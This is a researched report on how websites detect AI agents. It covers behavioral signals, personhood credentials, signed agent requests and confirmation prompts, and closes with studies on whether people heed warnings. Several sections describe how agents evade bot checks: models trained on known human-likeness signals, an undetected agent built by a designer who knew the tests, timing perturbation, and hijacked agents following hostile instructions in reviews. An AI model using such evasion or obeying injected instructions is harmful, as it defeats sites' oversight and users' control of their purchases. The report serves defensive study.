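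### What an AUC of 0.88 would catch

AUC doesn't show how many agents a shop could stop without rejecting too many customers. The earlier model, with two normal curves of equal spread, gives a rough estimate if a task's process signals are combined into one score. With an AUC of 0.88, the agents' average score is about 1.66 standard deviations below people's, so a shop that rejects 1% of people would catch about 25% of agents. With an AUC of 0.55, it would catch less than 2%.

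More tasks help. If the tasks are independent, the gap grows with the square root of their number, so four tasks double it. The last column of the table shows the results if scores on different tasks are modestly correlated within each group (0.3, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

| Tasks | Longest total time | Agents caught, independent tasks | Agents caught, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
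| 1 | 1 minute | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 minutes | 51% | 40% |
| 4 | 4 minutes | 84% | 53% |

Rmus and colleagues report generally low correlations between signals from different tasks, which is encouraging. But someone who is tired, has a tremor or is using a cracked phone has that problem in all four tasks. So I expect some correlation among real customers, which would concentrate false rejections on the same people.

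The bell curves matter most at the extreme end, where the shop sets its threshold. The study's 97 people are too few to check the curves there, because one percent of them is only about one person.

Four minutes is also much longer than a picture grid usually takes, which is about half a minute or less. Very few shops would make customers take four psychology tests before buying a T-shirt. A site can avoid the extra time by watching what visitors already do, such as typing an address or scrolling to the price.

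### Pointers, keys and pauses

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, recorded seven AI agents and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted on a forum, all on a website built for the study. The students typed more slowly than the agents and much less evenly. Their pointers traveled across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the next target. From behavior alone, a classifier could tell the students and each of the seven agents apart almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.999. (F1 combines missed and mistaken identifications, and 1 is perfect.)

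When the researchers trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, F1 fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. These scores also count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so the classifier may have done better at telling students from agents. Still, a detector trained on how people fill in a booking form may not work on a forum.

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) distinguished people from agents equally well, using 720 visits to a test shop. Four classifiers recognized every human visit in the test set and never mistook an agent for a person. Their only mistakes were confusing AI agents with simple scripts. However, the test set had only 24 human visits, from four people. Xu and Li also warn against relying on the timing of page requests, because it is easy to alter.

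These signals may reflect the software that operates the browser for an agent much more than how the agent thinks. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) attributes the pointer signal to this software. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for identifying which of 14 models was driving an agent. The agent's actions and their timing identified the model with an F1 of up to 96%, but a classifier trained with one set of control software did little better than chance with another. A software update could therefore remove a signal without any change to the model. The click order in the image grid does depend on the model, which chooses which picture to click next.

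Choudhary and colleagues also found that three of four detectors trained to separate people from ordinary bots mistook 30% to 39% of AI agents for people, while the fourth caught them all. Once the training data included agents, all four detectors caught every agent, even when the agents' pointer movements imitated people's. This result may overstate how well the detectors tell agents from people. The human sessions came from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs and the agents did other tasks, so the detectors may have been partly detecting the difference between tasks.

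*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) has the best human baseline. The study had 211 people take a survey in person, so there was no doubt who was answering. A typing check, which looked partly for typing that was too fast or too even, flagged none of these people but flagged every survey that three commercial agents completed on their own. Flagging none of 211 people is a very good result, but it is still compatible with a true false rejection rate of up to about 1.4%.

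The check did worse when a person helped the agent, catching one of the three commercial agents only 63% of the time. The T-shirt errand is this kind of mixed visit, because the shopper creates the account herself and the agent fills in the delivery form. A detector that must label the whole visit human or automated will be wrong about part of it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran their survey on seven online platforms. On Prolific, 6% of respondents failed at least one of the five best tests, not significantly more than the 2.4% who failed in person. On Mechanical Turk, which supplied the participants for the CAPTCHA studies of 2010 and 2023, 41% failed. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers, but researchers can no longer assume that an online pool provides a human baseline.

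### People whose movements are unusual

None of these studies recruited disabled people or people who use assistive technology as a separate group. Medical research gives some idea of what they might have found, because doctors use the same signals to detect illness.

*Quantifying device type and handedness biases* found that in a remote test for Parkinson's disease, measures of mouse movement were the best at identifying people with the disease. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports that most measures of typing rhythm differed between 102 people with the disease and 24 without it. *Discriminant Power of Smartphone-Derived Keystroke Dynamics for Mild Cognitive Impairment* found that people with mild cognitive impairment hold keys down longer and pause longer between them.

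Most agents type quickly and evenly, so a rule against such typing might never affect people who type slowly and unevenly. A detector that learned what is normal from 56 undergraduates is more worrying, because it could treat any unfamiliar rhythm as suspicious. Training the detector on each visitor's own rhythm might not solve this. *Modelling and Correcting the Effects of Tremor on Touchscreen Interaction* cites a four-week study of people with motor impairments whose performance varied significantly from one session to the next.

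Assistive technology can also make a person look like an agent. Dictation software may enter a whole sentence at once, much as an agent pastes text. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), agents mostly used the keyboard instead of the mouse, with one exception that looked human. People who can't use a mouse also rely on the keyboard.

Designers can make allowances for the input tools they know about. Zhang and colleagues, for example, set their typing check to accept the bursts of text that autocomplete produces. But a team that never tests with dictation users won't know what to allow for.

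### Does more capable mean more human-like?

Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents*, written by three of the researchers behind the 30-task study, argues that models are becoming more powerful without becoming more human. On three of the tasks, Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini behaved less like people than a much smaller open model did. If this holds generally, process signals should keep working for longer than the visual puzzles, because nobody needs a shopping agent to click on pictures in the order a person would.

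The company sells a product that depends on this claim, but other evidence supports it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models predict people's responses in hundreds of psychology experiments. The training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant made its predictions worse, and the loss was larger in newer models. The effect was still small, growing from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations across four generations of one model family. Two of the four people who wrote the 30-task study also worked on this paper.

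Other researchers disagree about whether larger models behave more like people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments in everyday reasoning and found that larger and newer models matched people's judgments better. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on 13 kinds of psychology task and found that larger models were not consistently closer to people.

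The trend may depend on the task and the measure, but it is less disputed that a gap remains between models and people. In CogGym, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions, while answers from one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's. These comparisons concern models' answers, and Wu and colleagues left out response times, so they provide little evidence about whether agents move a pointer or type like people.

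### When the signal becomes the target

These findings are for models that nobody has tried to make human-like. But attackers can use any signal they know about as a training target, and Rmus and colleagues tested this too. They trained several models to resemble people on one of three text-based tasks at a time, then had a classifier judge whether each run came from a person. The table gives the averages.

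| What the classifier looked at | Runs it took for people |
|---|---|
| The signals used in training | 66% |
| Other signals from the same task | 39% |
| A task the model had not trained on | 20% |

The best model passed as a person 90.5% of the time on the signals it had trained on. The classifier had an AUC of 0.89. Assuming normally distributed scores and a threshold halfway between the two groups, it would correctly identify only about 80% of real people. So training can completely close the gap between agents and people on signals the attacker knows. Training helped very little on new tasks, since some of the same models had passed up to 18% of the time before this training.

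Roundtable takes this as a sign of robustness and calls simulating human psychology "an exponentially more challenging task." I think that overstates how hard the attacker's task is, because an attacker only has to imitate the part of human psychology that a particular site measures.

The 20% also comes from models trained on a single task, which is a weak attack. Centaur, a model built to imitate people's choices in more than 160 experiments, passed as a person in 44% of runs without being trained against this classifier. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur also predicted people's behavior better on new tasks. Broad imitation seems to carry over to new tasks better than narrow imitation.

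There is also demand for models that imitate people broadly. Wu and colleagues mention using simulated people to test products, and Binz and colleagues hope to simulate patients and students. A model that convincingly simulates a customer might also pass for a human visitor to a website, though none of these uses involves getting past a bot check.

Keeping the tests secret helps a site for a while. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that could take their survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey, but never caught the one whose designer knew every test and could practice on them. That designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA v3, to avoid violating web browsers' terms and conditions. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) point out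 that people running agents can learn from every published set of tests which behavior to suppress. They expect the behavioral gap between agents and people to keep shrinking.

Sites can adapt as well. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that disturbing an agent's timing made their classifier much less accurate, but retraining it on the disturbed sessions restored most of its accuracy. A site can retrain this way only if it knows which sessions came from the new agents.

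For now, the main obstacle is cost. The agent that was never caught took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about 8, and each run cost $6.23 to earn $1. Using it to take surveys would lose money, but a scalper might still use it to buy a concert ticket and resell it for $100 more. Tchernichovski and Jacoby also note that the cost of running agents has been falling quickly.

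## Can people prove they are people, and agents declare themselves?

Puzzles and behavioral checks rely on differences between what people and agents do, so they get weaker as agents improve. A credential doesn't rely on those differences. An institution checks once that a person exists, usually with some step in the physical world, and gives that person a digital key that websites can check from then on. A blind shopper could show the key instead of solving a picture grid, and her typing rhythm wouldn't matter.

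*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this approach. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, designed not to reveal which one. It relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass as people offline or forge advanced cryptography.

Cryptography and in-person checks both have limits. Cryptography depends on a consensus, like the one behind CAPTCHAs, that nobody knows how to solve certain mathematical problems efficiently. An issuer needs to be able to replace its algorithms if that consensus changes. An in-person check only shows that a person was there on the day of issue. An agent can't show up at a passport office, but a person can get a credential there and later let an agent use it.

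### From the issuer to the shop

Suppose the T-shirt shop wants to allow one account per person. An issuer first has to check that each applicant exists and hasn't already received a credential from it. Adler and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The issuer can rely on an existing document such as a passport, measure part of the body and compare the result with earlier applicants, or ask existing credential holders to vouch for the newcomer. Vouching is good evidence that somebody exists, but it doesn't reliably show that they are new, because a person with two separate circles of friends may collect two credentials.

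The applicant's phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays with her and a public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys. If the issuer checks passports, it can record that a passport number has been used without recording which key went with it.

When the shopper opens an account, her phone sends the shop a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that she has a private key matching one of the public keys on the issuer's list. The proof reveals nothing else, including which public key is hers.

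On its own, this proof would let her open a thousand accounts. So the phone also computes a number called a nullifier from her credential and the shop's identity:

nullifier = f(private key, shop)

The function f is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A shopper always produces the same nullifier at this shop, so the shop can see that she already has an account. At another shop she produces a different one, and the shops can't match the two nullifiers, even if they and the issuer compare records.

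The shop can also use the nullifier to enforce a ban. If it closes a spammer's account and keeps the nullifier, the spammer can't return with the same credential. Cancelling a credential after a phone is lost is harder, because an issuer that protects privacy well may not know which key was on the phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, hardware tokens and short expiry dates, and accept that recovery may sometimes fail.

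Short expiry dates can also weaken bans. If renewal comes with a new private key, every nullifier changes, so a banned spammer escapes the ban at each renewal. An issuer that replaces "lost" credentials too readily creates the same problem.

Even a perfect system can only limit abuse. If a shop accepts credentials from k issuers and allows m accounts per credential, one person can open up to k × m accounts. With three issuers and one account per credential, a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts needs the cooperation of at least 3,334 people, however capable the spammer's agents are.

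### World ID and government wallets

The largest system of this kind is World ID. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. To enroll, a person looks into an Orb, a sphere that photographs the face and irises to confirm that this is a new person (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, but it doesn't endorse any system or evaluate whether World ID meets the paper's requirements.

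About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by the company's own count, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), up from 6 million in July 2024. That is roughly one person in 450 worldwide. Only about 1.1 million of them were in North America, so an American shop that required World ID would turn away nearly all its customers. Fewer than 1,000 Orbs existed worldwide, according to Briefly's *World ID wants you to put a cryptographically unique human identity*.

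In October 2026, World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* lists three kinds of proof in the app. Proof of Human is meant to show that the holder is a unique person, and it still requires an Orb. Proof of Presence needs only a quick check on the phone. Proof of Attributes confirms facts such as age or nationality from a government document. A site that accepts the phone check will reach far more people, but it loses the one-per-person limit that was the reason to ask for a credential.

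Governments have an advantage in enrolling people because most residents already hold official documents. A 2024 EU regulation gave member states until the end of 2026 to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that stores official documents and can prove individual facts from them. British Columbia, Canada, issues a "Person Credential," and some US states put driver's licenses on phones.

These wallets are not automatically personhood credentials. Estonia's national identity card, for example, deliberately identifies people when they sign contracts online. A wallet can also protect privacy without limiting how many proofs each person can give. If a shop receives a thousand anonymous proofs that a visitor is over 18, all of them could come from one wallet. For the shop to count people, the wallet would need something like a nullifier.

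### A genuine device, a touch and a unique person

Sites can also ask for evidence about the visitor's device, which is easier to get and proves less.

Device attestation shows that a request comes from genuine hardware running approved software. Apple has offered a version since 2022. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses a key built into its hardware to prove to Apple that it is a real Apple device. A second company then signs a token, which the phone passes to the website. This process hides the phone's identity from the website and the website's identity from Apple. *Keeping the internet authentic* (Collins, 2026) reports that in June 2026, Cloudflare and several browser makers were working on a broader protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents.

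A passkey is a private key that replaces the password for one account. The website sends a random challenge, and the device signs it after the user does something. The signed answer shows whether the user was present, meaning that somebody touched a sensor or pressed a button, and whether the device verified the user by a PIN, fingerprint or face. The fingerprint never leaves the device, so the website has to trust the device's report.

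| Proof | What the website learns | How many one person can have |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | The request came from a genuine device | One for each device they can buy |
| Passkey with user presence | Somebody touched the device that holds this account's key | As many as they like |
| Personhood credential | The visitor has a key that an issuer gave to one person | One from each issuer |

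Only the last of these limits the number of accounts a spammer can open. Adler and colleagues likewise argue that requiring a phone number, email address or hardware security key at sign-up prevents some duplicate accounts, but that none of these is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people.

### Who is making the choice?

Suppose the T-shirt shopper has a genuine phone, logs in with a passkey, and has tied her account to a personhood credential. If she then lets her agent use the browser, all three proofs remain valid while the agent orders the wrong size. The agent also benefits from the account history that hidden bot checks rely on.

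The proofs establish facts about a device, a moment and a key, so they can't show whether a person later delegates to an agent. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that wants its verified members to write their own messages. If a member signs up with a credential and then lets an agent write the messages, the site can't tell from the credential. It would have to go back to measuring behavior, for example by looking for accounts that are active at all hours.

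World has turned this kind of delegation into a product called AgentKit, which lets a verified person register one or more agents under the same World ID (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). A concert hall could then admit agents and still sell each person no more than four tickets, however many agents that person sends. This solves the ticket seller's problem quite well, but it doesn't show that the person wanted these particular tickets.

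To confirm that a person approves an important action, the site has to ask them again, preferably somewhere the agent can't answer. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends asking the person "are you sure?" again before anything unusual or irreversible. An answer given on a second device can be better evidence of approval, depending on what the agent can reach and exactly what the person approves.

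| How the shop asks | What a yes shows |
|---|---|
| It emails a code, and the agent can read the inbox | Nothing about the shopper |
| Her phone, which the agent can't control, displays "Approve sign-in?" | Somebody with the phone agreed to something |
| The same phone displays the shop's name and the price, and signs both | Somebody with the phone agreed to this purchase |

EU payment rules generally require online payments to have an approval that is valid only for one amount and one payee. If a hijacked agent changes the payee afterwards, the approval no longer matches and the bank can refuse the payment.

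A second device doesn't help if the agent can operate both, because the agent can then make the confirming click itself. This can happen by accident, for instance when a phone shares its messages or screen with the computer the agent uses. The click also means little if the shopper approves whatever appears, and attackers have sent repeated login requests to get people to approve one. Even the best version of this check excludes customers who have only one device.

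### Who would be left out, and who would be in charge?

Adler and colleagues themselves raise most of the objections to personhood credentials. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and some 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees may have trouble getting or keeping a credential. Biometrics would reach more people, but their accuracy can vary between demographic groups, and an issuer that scans only irises excludes anybody whose eyes it can't scan. Most designs also assume that people have a smartphone.

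They reply that several issuers should use different methods, so that someone without a passport could qualify another way. For some people, such a credential might be easier to get than any digital identity now available to them. They also suggest that sites keep basic service open to everyone and ask for a credential only for extras.

It may be hard to keep credentials optional, though. Adler and colleagues cite a result from economics that when trustworthy parties can easily prove they are trustworthy, they do so, and anyone who doesn't starts to look suspicious. They welcome this effect for agents, since an agent with no verified person behind it would stand out. But the same pressure would apply to people. Once most customers show a credential, a shop has good reason to treat the rest as probable bots. The rest would include refugees, people without smartphones, and people who don't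 trust any of the issuers.

Losing a credential could also lock someone out of many services at once. Having several issuers helps with this too, because the person can get a second credential from another issuer. Short expiry dates help as well, because the wait for a renewal is never long. But each additional issuer a site accepts lets every spammer open another account.

#### Lending and selling

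People can lend or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets people use one credential without limit, like the services that pay people a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs for bots. A limit per service makes this harder, because each holder has only one account to sell. Adler and colleagues also argue that people will ask a higher price for the only credential they have.

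One weakness in that argument is that the limit applies separately to each service, so someone who never buys concert tickets loses nothing by selling her place in the queue. Nearly everybody is in that position for any given concert, so a single place could sell for quite little. But each place would have to come from a different person, whereas a handful of workers can solve puzzles all day. An attacker who needs 10,000 accounts would have to find and pay thousands of people, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

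An issuer can also make holders prove from time to time that they are still the person who enrolled. This makes permanent sales riskier for the buyer, but it adds friction for everybody and doesn't stop a holder who is willing to cooperate with the buyer.

#### Surveillance and the power of issuers

The privacy guarantee covers only the credential. A shop can still recognize a customer by her browser, email address or delivery address. Some people may stop speaking freely online because they fear that a credential exposes them, even if it doesn't. A dishonest site could also demand a photo of a passport and pretend it is part of the check. The main reply to these objections is that the alternatives are worse. If websites have no other way to tell people from agents, many will ask for identity documents, which reveal exactly who each user is.

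Issuers would have a lot of power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. A dishonest issuer could add keys for people who don't exist, and outsiders might struggle to notice, because the list is designed not to show who holds which key. Adler and colleagues propose audits, published code and competition between issuers. They also suggest a consortium run like ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses.

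Several governments have restricted World ID's data collection, though some later lifted the restrictions. Axios reports that analysts have called the program "problematic on many levels" because of concerns about security and governance. World also has its own cryptocurrency, and Adler and colleagues had warned that such tokens can complicate an issuer's relationship with its users. When World launched a version for Zoom calls in October 2026, some of the first financial firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had also bought the token, according to Torpey. World offers to place Orbs, its eye-scanning devices, in clients' offices, where employees may find it hard to refuse a nominally voluntary scan that their employer has arranged.

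### Agents that sign their requests

Well-behaved programs have long identified themselves by putting a name in each request they send to a website, but any program can use any name. Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), the company that runs an agent keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key at a fixed location on its own domain. The agent signs each request, and the website looks up the public key to check the signature, which an impostor can't produce without the private key.

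Other companies have started to build on these signatures. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's reCAPTCHA uses them as one way to recognize agents, and that Visa has added a layer that lets merchants link a registered agent to a customer and control the payment.

Few agents consistently sign their requests so far. Meta began signing some requests from its agent Muse around October 12, 2026, without an announcement. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that DataDome, a bot-detection company, found signatures on only a few of Muse's requests. Loosemore points out that agents working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer.

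So a missing signature is very weak evidence that a visitor is an unwanted agent. In the invented shop with 900 people, 100 unwanted agents and 50 agents on legitimate errands, unwanted agents are 9.5% of all visitors. In the best case, where every legitimate agent signs and no unwanted one does, they are 10% of the visitors who don't sign. The shop can then safely admit the 50 that sign, but it learns almost nothing about the other 1,000 visitors.

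A signature also identifies the company that runs the agent, not the user who sent it. If one of Muse's users abuses a shop, the shop may have to choose between blocking all of Muse's users and blocking none. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem, and Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports one answer, a "Hashed User ID." This scrambled code for the user's account with the agent company lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition with unnamed members is taking agent identity to the IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet. A Hashed User ID only identifies an account, however, and one person may have several. A personhood credential could solve this problem if the agent company asked for one.

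A signature also doesn't show what the agent is about to do. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares having one to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it. An agent that has picked up hostile instructions from a customer review will still sign its next request with a valid signature.

### Agents that stop and hand back

Some agents don't try to get past checks. Google's browser agent may return account creation and payment to the user, and many agents in Roundtable's tests refused to attempt CAPTCHAs. An ordinary bot check can keep such agents from finishing a user's task. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, says websites were blocking both Muse and ChatGPT's agents, called Dots. Amazon blocked Muse on purpose, while human-verification prompts at Walmart, a partner, stopped agents by accident. Meta, Walmart,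 Stripe and others have since begun work on an open standard for how agents and businesses communicate.

If honest agents decline to solve a CAPTCHA and dishonest ones solve it, the CAPTCHA blocks shopping assistants and lets in spammers. Sites also can't count on agents declining, because each agent's maker can change that policy in an update.

When an agent hands a login back to its user, the site gets some evidence that a person was present at that moment. The agent then continues in the session the user opened. This works well enough for a sighted shopper, but a blind shopper can't solve a picture grid that her agent hands back to her.

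The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* argues that people work around unconditional bans on delegation. It recommends asking users to follow a policy and recording their reasons when they don't. This is more useful to a site than a ban it can't enforce, because the site at least learns which users have delegated and why.

#### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's case against Perplexity hasn't settled whether a shop may legally keep out an agent that its customer has chosen. The appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, and the judges also wrote that a ban on its shopping agent "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology," as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

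Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10, the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). These decisions concern only a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case is pending. The lawsuit continued after the August ruling (Begeek, *Perplexity force Amazon à accepter une nouvelle réalité du web*, 2026).

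Rijo (2026) concludes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. That goes further than the ruling, which covered only two computer-access laws. Amazon was blocking Muse within weeks.

### A test that only agents pass

Some websites have the opposite problem of admitting only agents. Moltbook, for instance, is a social network where agents post and vote, but people and simple scripts can pose as agents there. Several programmers have published reverse CAPTCHAs that require calculations no person could do in time, but Xu and colleagues point out that a ten-line script can do them too.

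Their own test, aCAPTCHA, checks three abilities: taking actions, reasoning about ordinary language, and remembering what happened earlier. The server generates a scenario from a random seed. The visitor has to read it and visit a series of web addresses in the right order, using information picked up along the way. A script without a language model should fail because it can't understand the text. A person should fail because of a time limit τ, chosen so that

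T_AI ≪ τ ≪ T_human

Agents need much less time than the limit, and people need much more. Xu and colleagues tried the test on agents running on several models, but they simulated people with a model of human thinking, so the claim that people are too slow still needs a trial with real people.

A person can also have an agent take the test. Passing shows that a capable agent is involved, but not who is directing it or whether it will behave well.

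The test wouldn't help the T-shirt shop much, because the shop wants to recognize agents that don't declare themselves. An agent posing as a person can fail the test on purpose or answer too slowly, just as it can leave its requests unsigned.

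## Do people read warnings and confirmation prompts?

No credential can show that the shopper wants this particular order, so the shop has to ask her, and asking protects her only if she reads the question. Most of the evidence on whether people read such messages comes from browser warnings and phone permission screens. Like the shop's confirmation prompt, these interrupt people who are doing something else and usually want to dismiss the message.

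A prompt works only if the person notices it, understands it, believes it, can judge the risk, and has something safe to do instead. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) used a similar list of steps from warning research in *Android Permissions* and pointed out that a failure at any step makes the later ones irrelevant. Small losses also compound, so if 80% (an invented figure) of the people who reach each step get past it, only about 33% get through all five.

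### Noticing and understanding

In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app would get, such as access to the internet or the owner's contacts, just before installing it. Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and interviewed 25 others while they installed apps. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. Of the 24 interviewees whose attention the researchers could judge, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. The interview rate was close to the survey rate, which is reassuring because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are.

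Even fewer people understood the list. Only 8 of 302 respondents (3%) correctly answered three questions about what a permission allows. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones. About half of all answers contained at least one correct option. Large headings probably caused some of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money," and 32% of people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who picked the right answer. In the interviews, only 9 of 25 people could say whether an app on their own phone was able to send text messages. One person who got it wrong had some Android programming experience.

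Five of the 25 could describe an app they had refused because of its permissions, although two of those five were very poor at explaining what permissions meant. People can evidently make a cautious choice without understanding the reason for it. At the time, refusing one permission meant giving up the whole app. Android now asks for the most sensitive permissions one at a time while the app is in use, so these percentages may not apply to current phones.

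### Believing the warning and judging the risk

A browser displays a certificate warning when it can't confirm a website's identity. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, but often the owner has just set up the site incorrectly. The user has to decide which is more likely.

Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009), in *Crying Wolf*, tested how people make that decision. They surveyed 409 people, then showed certificate warnings to 100 others in a laboratory as they looked up information on their bank's website and a university library's website. The table gives the share who continued despite the warning, as Akhawe and Felt (2013) report it.

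| Browser | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |

Lorrie Cranor, one of the researchers, told SCMagazineUS.com, "People don't read warnings and don't understand them when they do ..." according to iTnews' *Browser SSL warnings shown to be ineffective*. The lower rate for Firefox 3 is only partly good news, because some participants found its warning so complicated that they asked to use another browser.

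In one survey, fewer than half of respondents could explain a certificate warning in their own words. One said nothing bad would happen because they used a Mac, but a Mac offers no protection against someone intercepting the connection. In *Bridging the Gap in Computer Security Warnings*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, several inexperienced users thought they could ignore these warnings on a bank's website because banks are careful about security. But a careful bank is unlikely to set up its certificate wrongly, so a warning there is more likely to mean an attack.

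Laboratory studies probably exaggerate how often people ignore warnings. In a repeat of an earlier experiment, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users clicked through a warning on their bank's website, but more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them. Some felt safe there, and others wanted to finish the task.

### Twenty-five million real warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by studying how people responded to warnings at home and at work. They used anonymous reports from Firefox and Chrome on more than 25 million warnings, most from May and June 2013. The table gives the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users bypassed.

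| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be an imitation that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded five of the six kinds of warning most of the time. The warnings they heeded most often were also the most reliable, because both browsers used a list of malicious and imitation sites that was almost always right. Certificate warnings were false alarms much more often.

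The gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates for certificate warnings is partly due to how the browsers worked. Firefox by default remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Suppose somebody turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits another such site nine times. Firefox would record one click-through in two warnings (50%), and Chrome would record nine in ten (90%) for the same choices. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, so its click-through rate leaves out warnings that people might have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers.

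Requiring more clicks did little to stop people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome users got past malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though Chrome required two clicks and Firefox required one. Of the people who made the first two clicks on Firefox's certificate warning, 84% also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and then click as many times as necessary.

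Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of these warnings, so nearly everyone would miss important facts placed behind such a link.

### Heeded but not understood

Google then redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, replaced the technical terms with short, plain sentences. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the way to continue behind a small link marked "Advanced." They tested the wording and the design separately on users of early versions of Chrome:

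| Wording | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the design. After Google released the gray version to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

People still didn't understand the danger. The researchers collected 7,537 answers to short surveys. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new wording, 49% chose the right answer, compared with 38% for Chrome's old wording, but there were only two options, so guessing would have scored 50%. When the example was a bank's website, only 18% picked out bank statements as the information at risk, and 65% thought everything on the list was. Respondents rated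 an attack as more likely to succeed during online banking than while watching movies, so people in general don't share the mistaken belief that the warning is safer to ignore on a bank's website.

Felt and colleagues couldn't tell from the browser which warnings came from real attacks, so they showed that more people left, but not that people got better at distinguishing attacks from false alarms. That may be good enough for a certificate warning, where leaving usually does little harm. It would be a poor result for a shop, because customers want nearly every order they place. Suppose 10 of 1,000 orders contain a serious mistake, and a strongly worded confirmation prompt makes 58% of customers cancel regardless of what they ordered. The prompt would stop about six orders with mistakes and 574 good ones. A CAPTCHA that blocks more agents by rejecting more of everybody has the same weakness.

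### Why repetition wears a prompt out

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a message after seeing it repeatedly. This is not quite the same as deciding to ignore it. The brain responds less to something it has seen before, and people spend less time looking at a familiar picture because they fill in the rest from memory. They can therefore look at a prompt and miss a change in it without meaning to be careless.

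Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues (2016) used eye tracking to study this effect in *Your Memory is Working Against You*. They also designed a warning that kept changing its appearance, which held people's attention much better than an ordinary one. In the group's brain-imaging experiment with 25 people, a changing warning also slowed the decline in activity in brain regions related to attention.

Most such experiments last less than an hour, so they can't show whether attention recovers by the next morning. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) used brain imaging and eye tracking to measure people's attention to warnings over five working days. Attention recovered only partly from one day to the next and fell sharply over the week. In a separate three-week field experiment, people responded to permission warnings on their own devices. They heeded ordinary warnings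 less and less. The decline was much slower for warnings that changed their appearance, and people still heeded most of these at the end.

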